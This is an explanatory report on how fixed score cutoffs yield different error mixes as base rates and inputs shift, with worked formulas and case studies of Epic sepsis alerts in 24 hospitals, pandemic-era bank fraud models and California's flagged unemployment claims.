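# Fixed decision thresholds under changing base rates, and who governs their recalibration

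## How an unchanged cutoff comes to make different errors

Many automated systems give each case a score. Hospital software uses a patient's vital signs and laboratory results to score the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Banks score card payments for fraud, and breast-screening programmes score mammograms for signs of cancer. Someone picks a cutoff, or threshold, and the system flags every case that scores at or above it. A flag might page a nurse, hold a payment or send an image to a radiologist for another look.

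Developers often set the cutoff before the system goes into use, ideally in a large validation study, but the cases keep changing afterwards. Influenza arrives, a clinic buys a new scanner, or thieves find a new trick. The same cutoff then produces a different mix of errors, even though the software has not changed or broken.

### Four outcomes and two formulas

A flagging decision has four possible outcomes. The system can flag a true case (a true positive) or miss it (a false negative), and it can flag a non-case (a false positive, or false alarm) or correctly leave it unflagged (a true negative). Lucas and Jurgovsky (2020), in *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning*, present the counts of these outcomes in a two-by-two table called the confusion matrix. The usual performance measures are ratios of those counts.

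Sensitivity, which fraud researchers call recall, is the share of true cases that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags. Medical papers mostly report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. The flag rate is the share of everything assessed that the system flags. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of everything assessed that is a true case.

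Some agencies use "false positive rate" to mean the share of flags that are wrong, which is one minus PPV. That share can differ greatly from the standard false positive rate, as the example below shows.

Call the base rate $p$, the sensitivity $s$ and the false positive rate $f$. Among $N$ cases there are $pN$ true ones, of which the system flags $spN$. There are $(1-p)N$ non-cases, of which it flags $f(1-p)N$. Adding the two and dividing by $N$ gives the flag rate, and dividing the true flags by all flags gives PPV:

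$$\text{flag rate} = sp + f(1-p)$$

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

The number of missed cases is $(1-s)pN$.

Suppose a system handles 100,000 cases a month, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Its cutoff stays fixed, and only the base rate changes.

| Base rate | True cases | True cases flagged | False alarms | All flags | PPV | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
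| 0.5% | 500 | 400 | 4,975 | 5,375 | about 7% | 100 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 | about 25% | 400 |
| 6% | 6,000 | 4,800 | 4,700 | 9,500 | about 51% | 1,200 |

(At the 2% base rate the false positive rate is 5%, while about 75% of flags are wrong. An agency that reports 75% and a vendor that reports 5% may be describing the same system.)

Suppose the base rate falls from 2% to 0.5%. The number of flags drops by about a sixth, which a quiet month could explain, but PPV drops by more than two thirds. Reviewers who used to find one true case in every four flags now find one in about thirteen. A manager who watches only the length of the queue will notice little of this. The flag rate can be written as $f + p(s-f)$, so even with no true cases, the system would flag 5% of everything, or 5,000 cases a month. Most of the queue was false alarms to begin with, so losing true cases can't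 shorten it much.

A rise in the base rate is harder to interpret. At 6%, the queue grows by nearly half and looks better than before, because half the flags are now correct. Meanwhile, missed cases triple from 400 to 1,200, but they never enter the queue. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* draws on tuberculosis testing to make the same point that, whatever a test's sensitivity and specificity, prevalence determines how many cases it misses and how many healthy people receive needless treatment.

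The PPV formula fits measured data well. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tested one detector on three pools of data tied to US economic announcements. In two of the pools, where 100% and 82% of the items were true cases, precision averaged 95.5%. In the third, where 10.5% were true cases, precision was 18.3%, close to the formula's 17.7%. That calculation used the third pool's own sensitivity, so the match confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that sensitivity stays the same from one pool to another.

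When the base rate is low, the false positive rate has the most influence on positive predictive value (PPV), because it applies to the large group of non-cases. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for invented references in papers, reports a PPV of 4.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 when 2% of references are fabricated, or about 24 false alarms in every 25 flags. A more conservative tool did better at that base rate even though it caught fewer of the fabrications. Conversely, testing on a sample rich in true cases inflates PPV. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), about 71% of the test images showed cancer, and 95% of the model's biopsy recommendations were correct. That PPV falls to 29% when recomputed for a population in which 5% of nodules are malignant.

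The area under the ROC curve (AUC), the most familiar summary of a scoring model, does not reflect these changes in error. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. It measures ranking, so it does not depend on the base rate or the cutoff. A comparison in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) shows how this can mislead. On diabetes data where the condition was more common in the target population than in the source, one model beat a baseline by 0.089 on F1, an average of PPV and sensitivity, with both cutoffs fixed at 0.5. The advantage disappeared once the baseline could choose its own cutoff on the source data, while AUC remained unchanged throughout.

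### What changes and what holds still

The example assumed that sensitivity and the false positive rate stay constant. Whether they do depends on what has changed in the world. Here, $X$ denotes the model's inputs and $Y$ the true status of the case.

In a prevalence shift, the base rate changes but cases and non-cases each look the same as before. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, call this prior probability shift and define it as a change in the distribution of $Y$ with $P(X \mid Y)$ unchanged. Since the score is a function of the inputs, the distribution of scores within each class also stays the same, and so does the share of each class above any given cutoff. Sensitivity and the false positive rate therefore stay constant, while PPV, the flag rate and the error counts change as shown in the table. Seasonal influenza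 is a fair clinical approximation, since many more patients have it in January than in June, but with much the same fever and cough. The cleanest fraud example is one that developers create themselves. Because fraud is so rare, they often train on a sample from which they have randomly dropped most of the legitimate payments, as Lucas and Jurgovsky describe. Each class keeps its usual appearance, but the base rate is far lower in use than in training.

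Input shift is a change in the distribution of $X$. In its strict form, which Dockès and colleagues call covariate shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. A patient with given symptoms is as likely to be ill as before, but the clinic sees a different mix of patients. Input shift can change every quantity defined above. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, of whom 900 have a 1% risk, 80 have a 10% risk and 20 have a 50% risk, and its system flags everyone at 10% or more. It flags 100 patients, including 18 of the 27 who are ill, so sensitivity is 67%, the false positive rate is 8% and PPV is 18%. Then sicker patients arrive, and the three risk groups become 700, 200 and 100. Every individual risk estimate is still correct, but the system now flags 300 patients, and sensitivity is 91%, the false positive rate 25% and PPV 23%.

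A change of equipment can also change the errors a fixed cutoff makes. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial cancer-detection model on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used machines from three manufacturers. At a cutoff of 23 on its hundred-point scale, the model flagged 5.0% of the images from Philips machines and 23.5% of those from Siemens machines. Sensitivity was 65.7% on Philips and 90.5% on Siemens. Cancers made up about 0.6% of cases on both, so prevalence cannot account for the gap. The Philips sensitivity is a rough estimate because it is based on only 35 cancers, but the scores differed plainly across thousands of images, with a median of 3 on Philips and 10 on Siemens.

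A new scanner produces different pixels from the same breast, and a given pattern of pixels may no longer mean what it did. This is not quite covariate shift in the strict sense, and Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, treat it as a separate type, acquisition shift. They found that their mammography model kept its AUC on unseen scanners, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity at the old cutoff changed substantially. On one scanner, sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.295 at that cutoff and 0.651 after they realigned the scores. A simulated software update that only sharpened the images also changed the balance.

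In fraud detection, inputs shift regularly with the calendar. Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, trained classifiers to tell one day's in-shop card payments from another's, reasoning that the easier two days are to tell apart, the more buying behaviour differs between them. The days fell into groups that matched weekends and holidays. When honest customers shop differently on a holiday, the false positive rate can rise or fall even if fraudsters behave as before.

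The remaining kind of change is one in the relation between inputs and outcome that the new base rate cannot explain. A prevalence shift also alters $P(Y \mid X)$, but only because a patient with a given symptom is more likely to have a disease when the disease is more common. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, cite the arrival of COVID-19, which changed what a fever implied about bacterial sepsis and led the University of Michigan Hospital to switch off its Epic sepsis alerts. Their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* gives the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. Older assays came back positive almost exclusively in heart attacks, but newer, more sensitive ones can be positive in a variety of settings, so a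 model trained on the old assay misestimates risk from the new one. In fraud the change is often deliberate. When thieves learn to make their payments resemble ordinary ones, more fraudulent payments score below the cutoff and sensitivity falls, regardless of the base rate. Unlike input shift in its strict form, which leaves the risk estimates right, a changed relation makes them wrong and may also put the cases in the wrong order.

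### Why real events mix them

Actual events rarely fit these definitions, partly because diseases have causes. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* points out that the prevalence of a disease's causes is what actually varies, though people speak of the prevalence of the disease. If a new virus becomes a leading cause of pneumonia, there is more pneumonia, different people have it, and it looks different on a scan. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) uses this case to illustrate a changed relation: after 2020, a patchy opacity on a chest X-ray that would once have been labeled bacterial pneumonia might mean COVID-19.

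Cases also tend to be more severe where a condition is more common. A specialist clinic sees more true cases than a family doctor, and its patients are sicker and score further above the cutoff, so sensitivity is likely to be higher there too. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating sensitivity and specificity as stable "for all intents and purposes", but notes in a parenthesis that population factors can make them vary with prevalence. That exception may matter more than the general advice to someone using a fixed cutoff throughout an epidemic.

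Unmeasured factors make it hard to separate a shift in the inputs from a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes dropping the requirement that $P(Y \mid X)$ stay constant under covariate shift, because a factor the model never sees can influence both the inputs and the outcome. When that factor changes, patients' inputs change, and so does the risk for patients with the same inputs. In payment systems, two populations change independently. In the example that opens *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), fraudsters devise new strategies while legitimate buyers take up mobile wallets.

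A change in the base rate does not establish that a prevalence shift has occurred. In the fraud data behind *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the fraud rate fell from 4.32% to 3.13% and then rose to 3.75% over successive periods. The inputs also changed, and tests found no change in the relation between inputs and fraud. Taken at face value, these results describe an input shift that changed the fraud rate. But a prevalence shift this small would have changed $P(Y \mid X)$ only a little, perhaps too little for the tests to detect. The distinction matters because the cutoff's owner can count on sensitivity to stay the same only in a prevalence shift.

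Misdiagnosis is easy even in a large event. Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, studies a public set of labelled Bitcoin transactions in which the illicit share collapses from 11.6% to 0.3% during the test period, and calls this a textbook prevalence shift. The errors do not fit that description. A prevalence shift leaves sensitivity alone and drags PPV down, whereas Maganti describes sensitivity falling while precision holds up. Maganti's explanation is that a decision boundary suited to the old base rate is in the wrong place for the new one. It may well be, but a boundary in the wrong place still catches the same share of illicit transactions as before, provided they look as they used to. Probably they had stopped doing so. Maganti's evidence against this is that the overall distribution of inputs barely moved, but when 99.7% of transactions are legitimate, the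 overall distribution reveals almost nothing about the illicit few. (One time step had three of them among 960 transactions, so chance may explain part of the drop.)

### Calibration, and three kinds of correction

Many systems present their scores as probabilities, and calibration is the agreement between those probabilities and observed frequencies. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, gives the example that a predicted risk of 10% is correct if about 10% of such patients die. Calibration is separate from discrimination, the ability to rank true cases above non-cases. A model can rank perfectly and still give probabilities that are all double what they should be. *Perioperative risk scores* describes the two usual checks of calibration. Predictions pass the first, known as calibration-in-the-large, if they are right on average, so that about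 5% of patients have the event when the mean prediction is 5%. The calibration slope assesses the spread of the predictions, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low.

A prevalence shift damages calibration while leaving discrimination intact. The model still computes the same probability from the same inputs, but after the base rate falls, fewer of the cases it marks "25%" turn out to be positive. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on 30 medical imaging tasks by resampling the test images until the most common class outnumbered the rarest by up to ten to one. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance. Cutoffs tuned on balanced development data were also no longer the best, because the measures used to tune them, such as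 accuracy and F1, depend on the base rate. Few developers seem to attend to this. Of 53 studies that had used the same image collections, Godau and colleagues found only one that explicitly mentioned recalibration.

The simplest correction is to move the cutoff, which changes how many cases the system flags but not their order or their printed probabilities. Lowering the cutoff catches more true cases but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. How much a new cutoff can achieve depends on how well the model ranks the cases it now receives. When Blum and colleagues lowered the cutoff for Philips mammograms from 23 to 16, sensitivity rose from 65.7% to 77.1% and the false positive rate rose from about 5% to 8%. Sensitivity on Siemens images was 87.8%, with a cutoff chosen for that machine.

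Recalibration adjusts the map from scores to probabilities without refitting the whole model. The simplest version changes only the intercept, raising or lowering every predicted risk together until the average is right. If only the base rate has changed, Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. A fuller version also rescales the slope. Temperature scaling, a popular method for neural networks, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant, which makes its predictions more or less extreme. In a two-class problem, it leaves a prediction of 50% unchanged, so it cannot shift all the risks up or down. Godau and colleagues found it insufficient under prevalence shift until they added an intercept and weighted the classes by their expected frequency.

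Whether recalibration changes who is flagged depends on whether the cutoff applies to the predicted risk or to the raw score. If a hospital flags every patient with a predicted risk above 20%, and recalibration lowers all the predictions, fewer patients are flagged even though the threshold is still 20%. If the cutoff applies to the raw score, the same patients are flagged as before and only the displayed risk changes. In this report, "retuning" means any deliberate change to the cutoff, or to the map from raw scores to predicted risks, that changes who is flagged.

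Refitting goes further and re-estimates the weights the model gives its inputs, so it can change the order of the cases. It becomes necessary when the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. *Learning from drops*, a review of cancer blood tests, describes a sequence of increasingly extensive updates, from the intercept alone to the intercept and slope, then revised predictor effects, and finally new predictors. It recommends the less extensive updates while discrimination holds. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, similarly notes that simple updates become difficult once predictor effects differ between the old and new settings.

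More extensive updates need more labelled cases, especially true cases. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* compared an unchanged score with a refitted one in four survey years. Refitting on 250 labelled responses made the ranking worse in all four years, lowering the median AUC by 0.036 to 0.043. Those samples typically contained only 19 to 27 suicide attempts. At a base rate of 0.5%, 250 cases drawn at random would contain one or perhaps two true cases.

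## What happened to clinical and fraud cutoffs during COVID-19

In the spring of 2020, the mix of hospital patients, bank card purchases and unemployment claims changed within weeks. The best-known scoring system switched off during the pandemic was a sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital. Writers on medical AI often cite it as a model that stopped working because of the pandemic. That may be true, but there is little evidence for it, and the records from finance and public benefits have different gaps.

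### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, supplies its sepsis model to hundreds of US hospitals. The model scores each inpatient from 0 to 100. The score reflects the percent chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours, according to Karandeep Singh, who headed the University of Michigan's clinical AI oversight committee, in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Michigan's hospital sent alerts at a score of 6, and many other hospitals did so at 5 or 6.

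A cutoff that low allows many false alarms. Even with perfectly calibrated scores, a patient who barely triggered an alert would have a 94% chance of not developing sepsis in that window.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems, based in Michigan, New York, Boston and St Louis, from November 2019 to late April 2020. They lined the hospitals up by the date of each one's first COVID-19 case and allowed at most one alert per patient per day. They also applied a cutoff of 6 to every hospital's scores throughout, so a change of cutoff cannot explain what they found. (A hospital that alerted at 5 would have had more alerts than they counted.)

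The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% in the week beginning 21 days before the first COVID-19 case to 21% in the week beginning 21 days after it. Between those two weeks, alerts per day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%.

| Week beginning | Patients | Alerts per day | Share alerting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
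| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The number of patients in the hospitals fell before most of the rise in alerts. Over the first two weeks, the census fell by 30% while alerts rose by 13%. The census barely changed after that, but alerts rose another 44% by the fifth week.

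Cancelled elective surgery accounts for much of the early change. Patients in hospital for planned operations are less likely than others to trigger a sepsis alert, so sending them home reduces the number of patients but leaves most of the alerts in place. Cancellations can't explain the whole rise, though. If none of the missing patients had ever triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have equalled 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. The share reached 21% because this smaller group triggered 410 more alerts a day.

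COVID-19 patients probably set off most of those alerts. Many may have been warranted, since, as Wong and colleagues note, more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave went to intensive care or died. The share generally rose at larger hospitals, while the change varied among smaller ones.

### Were the Michigan alerts spurious?

Michigan's clinical AI governing committee paused the hospital's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported that alerts had risen to levels that, in Singh's words, "felt untenable".

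The usual account of the pause comes from *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter that attributed it to "spurious alerting" and a change in what a fever indicated. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Shift Happens* goes further, saying that COVID-19 made the Epic tool "ineffective". Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* conflates the pause with a separate Michigan study in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, as though the pandemic had caused the misses. That study used hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic.

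The letter does not count right and wrong alerts. The 24-hospital study, published four months later, reports many counts but did not evaluate accuracy, which it lists as a limitation. It says that cancelled surgery and sicker patients can explain why a higher share of patients triggered alerts. Singh, an author of both papers, offered two explanations in the University of Michigan article, sicker patients and a model thrown off by the change in cases. The two papers leave open why the share rose.

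If patients were sicker and the model's risk estimates remained right, the extra alerts were what the hospital intended when it chose a cutoff of 6, and PPV could even have risen. If fever and fast breathing were now often caused by a virus, the model was overestimating the risk of bacterial sepsis, and PPV would have fallen. Alerts increase in both cases, so counting them can't show which explanation is right.

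The model's earlier accuracy helps to rule out a third possibility, a plain prevalence shift, meaning more sepsis of the familiar kind. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites research on admitted patients that found a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a review for clinicians, reports that the model alerted on 18% of hospital stays. These figures imply a base rate of about 6.5% and a false positive rate of about 17%. Doubling the base rate would raise the flag rate only from 18% to 19% if sensitivity and the false positive rate stayed the same. Even if every patient had sepsis, the model would flag only 33%, less than double the original share, whereas the share in the 24 hospitals more than doubled. The comparison is rough, because one set of figures is per hospital stay at a single centre and the other is per day across many, but a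 prevalence shift alone looks far too weak to have produced the surge. The distribution of scores must have changed among septic patients, the others, or both.

With a PPV of 12%, about seven in eight alerts were already false before the pandemic, and the nurses had put up with them. Even if PPV had not changed, 43% more alerts would have meant 43% more false alarms while the nurses were caring for unusually ill patients. Most of these alerts could fairly have been called "spurious", as could most alerts in 2019.

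The pause may still have been justified. Wong and colleagues note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short. They add that hospitals had built many of their sepsis workflows for bacterial infection, and that these may not suit COVID-19. A correct alert could therefore start the wrong treatment. Correct alerts were also hard to identify, because a coronavirus infection can itself cause sepsis. A reviewer checking the April alerts would first have had to decide whether a patient with severe COVID-19 was a true case or a false alarm.

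The pause also had a downside, because the model no longer alerted staff to septic patients. How much harm this did depends on how many of those patients the alerts had been catching before the nurses did, which neither the letter nor the 24-hospital study measures.

Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 on 227,091 inpatient stays and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.63 in the earlier Michigan study. PPV remained low and the alert burden high, so a similar surge could put nurses in much the same position again.

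### Banks and payment-fraud systems

Many accounts from finance describe the same months, but very few include numbers. The most systematic source is an August 2020 Bank of England survey, described in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020). The Bank received 32 replies but excluded the six from insurers as too few to be representative. The remaining 26 banks held about 88% of UK bank assets. About 35% of these banks, or nine, reported that the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine learning models.

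The survey asked about machine learning in general, so the 35% does not isolate fraud models. Bholat and colleagues suggest that large movements in unemployment and mortgage forbearance, where lenders let borrowers put off payments, had forced banks to recalibrate their models, including traditional ones. Those variables matter most for predicting who will repay a loan, so this explanation fits credit models better than fraud models. Nine banks noticed a problem, but the survey let banks describe an effect only as small or large, and the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) acknowledges that the answers leave the extent of the damage unknown.

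For payment fraud, there is at least a convincing account of how models could go wrong. Chartis Research's *Fraud-busting in the new 'normal'* explains that fraud models often learn a baseline of normal activity and flag departures from it. Lockdowns made such departures common among legitimate customers. FF News describes a surge in grocery deliveries and a collapse in spending on restaurants and travel. A customer who had never bought food online and suddenly placed three large orders in a week could look much like a thief with a stolen card. Dataversity gives two subtler examples. People short of money switched to prepaid phones, which fraudsters also favour because they are hard to trace. Others moved in with relatives, so their names no longer matched a lease or utility bill at their address.

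These are input shifts among honest customers, and they would raise the false positive rate at an unchanged cutoff. Several firms reported this. Chartis said fraud-detection systems were "swamped with false positives". The Paypers' *Fraud management during challenging times*, an industry interview, reported that machine learning tools had not adjusted quickly enough and that some merchants were struggling with high numbers of false positives.

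Most of these accounts come from vendors, whose diagnoses tend to match what they sell. The interview in The Paypers recommends combining machine learning with human expertise. Cybersource, which sells fraud tools to merchants, concluded that COVID-19 had exposed the risks of relying too much on machine learning. FICO's *New Data Shows 3x Jump in Medical Equipment Fraud* reports that the pandemic had sent banks' fraud systems into overdrive, but that "luckily" the company's own Falcon platform could detect new patterns as they emerged. In PaymentsJournal's *How has COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (2020), an executive at NuData, a fraud-prevention company owned by Mastercard, explained that a big change in behaviour can throw off fraud models. David Bailey, head of payments strategy at the bank Santander, had less reason to exaggerate, as a customer of such tools. He told FF News that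 the crisis showed AI still needs people to make sense of the bigger picture. His comment supports the general account but doesn't indicate how large the problem was.

None of these firms gives a false positive rate for the months before and after the lockdowns. "High numbers of false positives" is a count, which rises with volume. If a shop's online orders double and nothing else changes, its false alarms also double, but its false positive rate stays the same. Fraud was also changing, as FICO's threefold jump in medical equipment fraud suggests, so the base rate and the inputs probably changed together in some categories.

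Bholat and colleagues report that one large UK bank cut its false positives in money-laundering detection by 70%. They define a false positive as a notification that does not lead the bank to file a suspicious activity report. A bank could reduce that number simply by raising its cutoff and missing more crime, so the 70% figure doesn't show whether detection improved without the number of missed cases.

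### California's suspended unemployment claims

Unlike the hospital and bank cases, public benefits provide a large count of wrongly flagged claims. In December 2020, California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits, had Thomson Reuters screen 9.7 million pandemic claims for signs of fraud, according to its letter to the State Auditor (EDD, 2021).

According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), fraud screening flagged 1.1 million unemployment claims. California's Employment Development Department (EDD) stopped the payments without warning and told the claimants to prove their identity. Eventually 600,000 of the claims turned out to be legitimate, and those workers had gone several weeks without benefits.

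That is enough to put a ceiling on PPV. If every claim that nobody confirmed was fraudulent, then

$$\text{PPV} \le \frac{1{,}100{,}000 - 600{,}000}{1{,}100{,}000} \approx 45\%$$

The true figure was probably lower. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *LAO Report Overview* (2022) explains why people with genuine claims may never have answered EDD's requests to confirm their identity. Many had already used up their benefits and had little reason to reply, and others may have given up after failing to get their documents through. An early tally reported in Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* supports this. By February 2021, about 409,000 people had verified their identities and about 454,000 had never opened the email asking them to. EDD knew or suspected fraud in only 67,000 cases, roughly 6% of the 1.1 million.

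The 1.1 million claims EDD sent for identity checks were among about 1.4 million it stopped. If the other 300,000 or so were all fraudulent, the ceiling for all 1.4 million would be 57%. Identity checks also catch impostors but not people who lie under their own names. The Legislative Analyst's Office considers such lies relatively uncommon, so they probably don't raise the ceiling by much.

The privacy group EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) asked the US Federal Trade Commission to act against the tool and cited an "accuracy rate" of 46%. This figure is the same ceiling on PPV, rounded differently. Accuracy would be the share of all 9.7 million decisions that were right, which EDD could not have known without investigating the claims it did not flag. The standard false positive rate was at least 6%, since the tool wrongly flagged at least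 600,000 of at most 9.7 million legitimate claims.

EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment* dates California's first use of the tool to December 2020, nine months into the pandemic. The safest description is therefore a score newly applied to a population that had changed a great deal, and nothing in the record supports treating this as a case of old cutoffs overtaken by the pandemic. The vendor's product was older, and its rules may have carried over assumptions from before the pandemic, but EDD also defined some of the work itself with technical guidance from Thomson Reuters. Documents from Washington, D.C., that EPIC obtained describe a risk score from 0 to 100, several tiers of alert, and continual fine-tuning after the system went live. Neither EPIC nor EDD gives the score, or the combination of alerts, at which California stopped a payment.

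EDD processed 3.8 million claims in 2010, the worst full year of the previous recession, and 18.8 million between March 2020 and January 2021. Many of the pandemic claims came through a new federal programme that served workers whom ordinary unemployment insurance does not cover and lacked the usual safeguards against fraud. The Legislative Analyst's Office says fraud probably accounts for less than 1% of claims in the regular state programme. It also reports an official estimate that 94% of the money lost to benefit fraud in the pandemic went through federally funded programmes.

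Suppose California's Employment Development Department (EDD) had kept its fraud tool's settings when fraud fell back to 1% of claims, and the false positive rate had stayed at 6%. Even if the tool had caught every fraudulent claim, at most about 14% of the claims it flagged would have been fraudulent. EDD and Thomson Reuters recalibrated the rules in January 2022, aiming to stop fewer legitimate claims while still catching fraud. EDD describes a plan to test the tool with a confusion matrix but publishes no error rates, and state law allows it to withhold details that might help fraudsters.

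EDD's published totals may not be reliable. EDD credits the tool with preventing 703,378 fraudulent claims in 2020, more than the 500,000 claims left unconfirmed in the Legislative Analyst's Office's figures. Some of those 703,378 may come from the 300,000 claims that went through other checks. But the Legislative Analyst's Office found that EDD counted state claims as fraud when workers did not confirm their identity. If EDD followed the same practice here, its tally of prevented fraud includes genuine claimants who gave up. Thomson Reuters, citing an EDD information sheet, advertised that its product had helped to prevent up to $60 billion in fraudulent claims in California, but a later EDD table credits the tool with about $10.6 billion from 2020 to 2022.

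The State Auditor criticised EDD for acting too late. By the time it stopped the suspicious claims, it had paid those claimants $19.5 billion. The amount of fraud the screening missed is unknown, so its sensitivity can't be calculated.

California's fraud flags had a PPV of 45%, compared with 12% in normal times for the Michigan nurses' model. But each false alarm in California did far more harm, because a flag cut off someone's income until they could prove who they were. The Legislative Analyst's Office suggests that EDD could have given people 30 days' notice before stopping payment. This would have spared many of the 600,000 their missed payments without changing the cutoff or PPV, though it would also have let some fraudsters collect for another month.

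### Flags without error counts

The hospital study tracks a fixed cutoff through the pandemic but does not measure its errors. California's figures include some of the errors but have no earlier period for comparison. These episodes show that flags can surge within weeks and that an institution may have to act before anyone knows whether the flags are right, but not how much accuracy an unchanged cutoff lost or whether a different cutoff would have done better.

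*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* measured this for a Veterans Health Administration risk score. At Michigan, a useful start would have been to check a few hundred patient charts from February and April 2020, some with alerts and some without, for sepsis. But the clinicians best placed to read those charts were busy caring for patients.

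## The case for leaving the score cutoff where it is

Decision theory offers a standard for judging whether Michigan's hospital or California's benefits agency should have moved its cutoff. The right cutoff depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and an epidemic or a wave of fraud does not necessarily change that. This is the basis of the best argument for leaving a cutoff alone until a formal review changes it.

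### How error costs set the cutoff

Suppose the score is a calibrated probability $q$ that a case is true. A false positive costs $C_{FP}$, a false negative costs $C_{FN}$, and correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the case is a mistake only if it is a non-case, so the expected cost of flagging is $(1-q)C_{FP}$. The expected cost of not flagging is $qC_{FN}$. Flagging is therefore at least as good when

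$$(1-q)\,C_{FP} \le q\,C_{FN}$$

and solving for $q$ gives the cutoff $t$:

$$q \ge t = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 10%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), a standard source for this result, gives a more general version in which correct decisions also have costs. The cutoff then depends on how much more each error costs than the correct decision in the same case.

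The base rate affects the decision only through $q$ and does not appear in the formula for the cutoff. When influenza spreads, a feverish patient is more likely to have it, so $q$ rises and may cross the cutoff, but the cutoff does not change.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, give the example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They put the chance of death or severe illness at 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a detected one and 5% for a benign tumour that surgeons remove unnecessarily. Missing a cancer therefore adds 80 percentage points of risk and a false positive adds 5, which gives a cutoff of 5/85, or about 6%. In their data, the cutoff with the fewest errors was 31%. Among 1,000 women at their study's 41% prevalence, the 6% cutoff would produce about 240 errors and the 31% cutoff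 about 140. But most of the errors at 6% are unnecessary operations. Using the same estimates of harm, errors at the 6% cutoff would cause about 18 additional deaths or severe illnesses, compared with about 44 at 31%.

A fixed rule can set different cutoffs for different payments. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Approving a payment earns 2% of its value if it is legitimate and loses all of it if it is fraudulent. These figures imply a cutoff at a fraud probability of about 15% for a $100 payment and just under 4% for a $1,000 payment. The bank should therefore refuse some large payments that are very probably legitimate, and it should keep the same cutoffs whether fraud is common or rare.

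More flags are then the correct response to a real surge in cases. In the earlier clinic example, the number of flags tripled because patients were sicker, and every risk estimate stayed correct. If the 10% cutoff reflected the harm done by each kind of error, the clinic was right to want all the extra flags. The same would be true of the 24 hospitals in spring 2020 if Epic's scores had stayed calibrated.

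The false positive rate is a poor guide here because it averages over many cases, whereas the cost formula concerns the case exactly at the cutoff. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, show the problem with demographic groups. If one group contains more high-risk people than another, their error rates will generally differ even when every risk estimate is accurate and everyone faces the same cutoff. Error rates can differ between two months for the same reason. PPV is also an average. Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025), in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, report that 9% of women at or above the usual cutoff on a blood test for ovarian cancer have the disease, but a woman exactly at the cutoff has a risk of only 1%.

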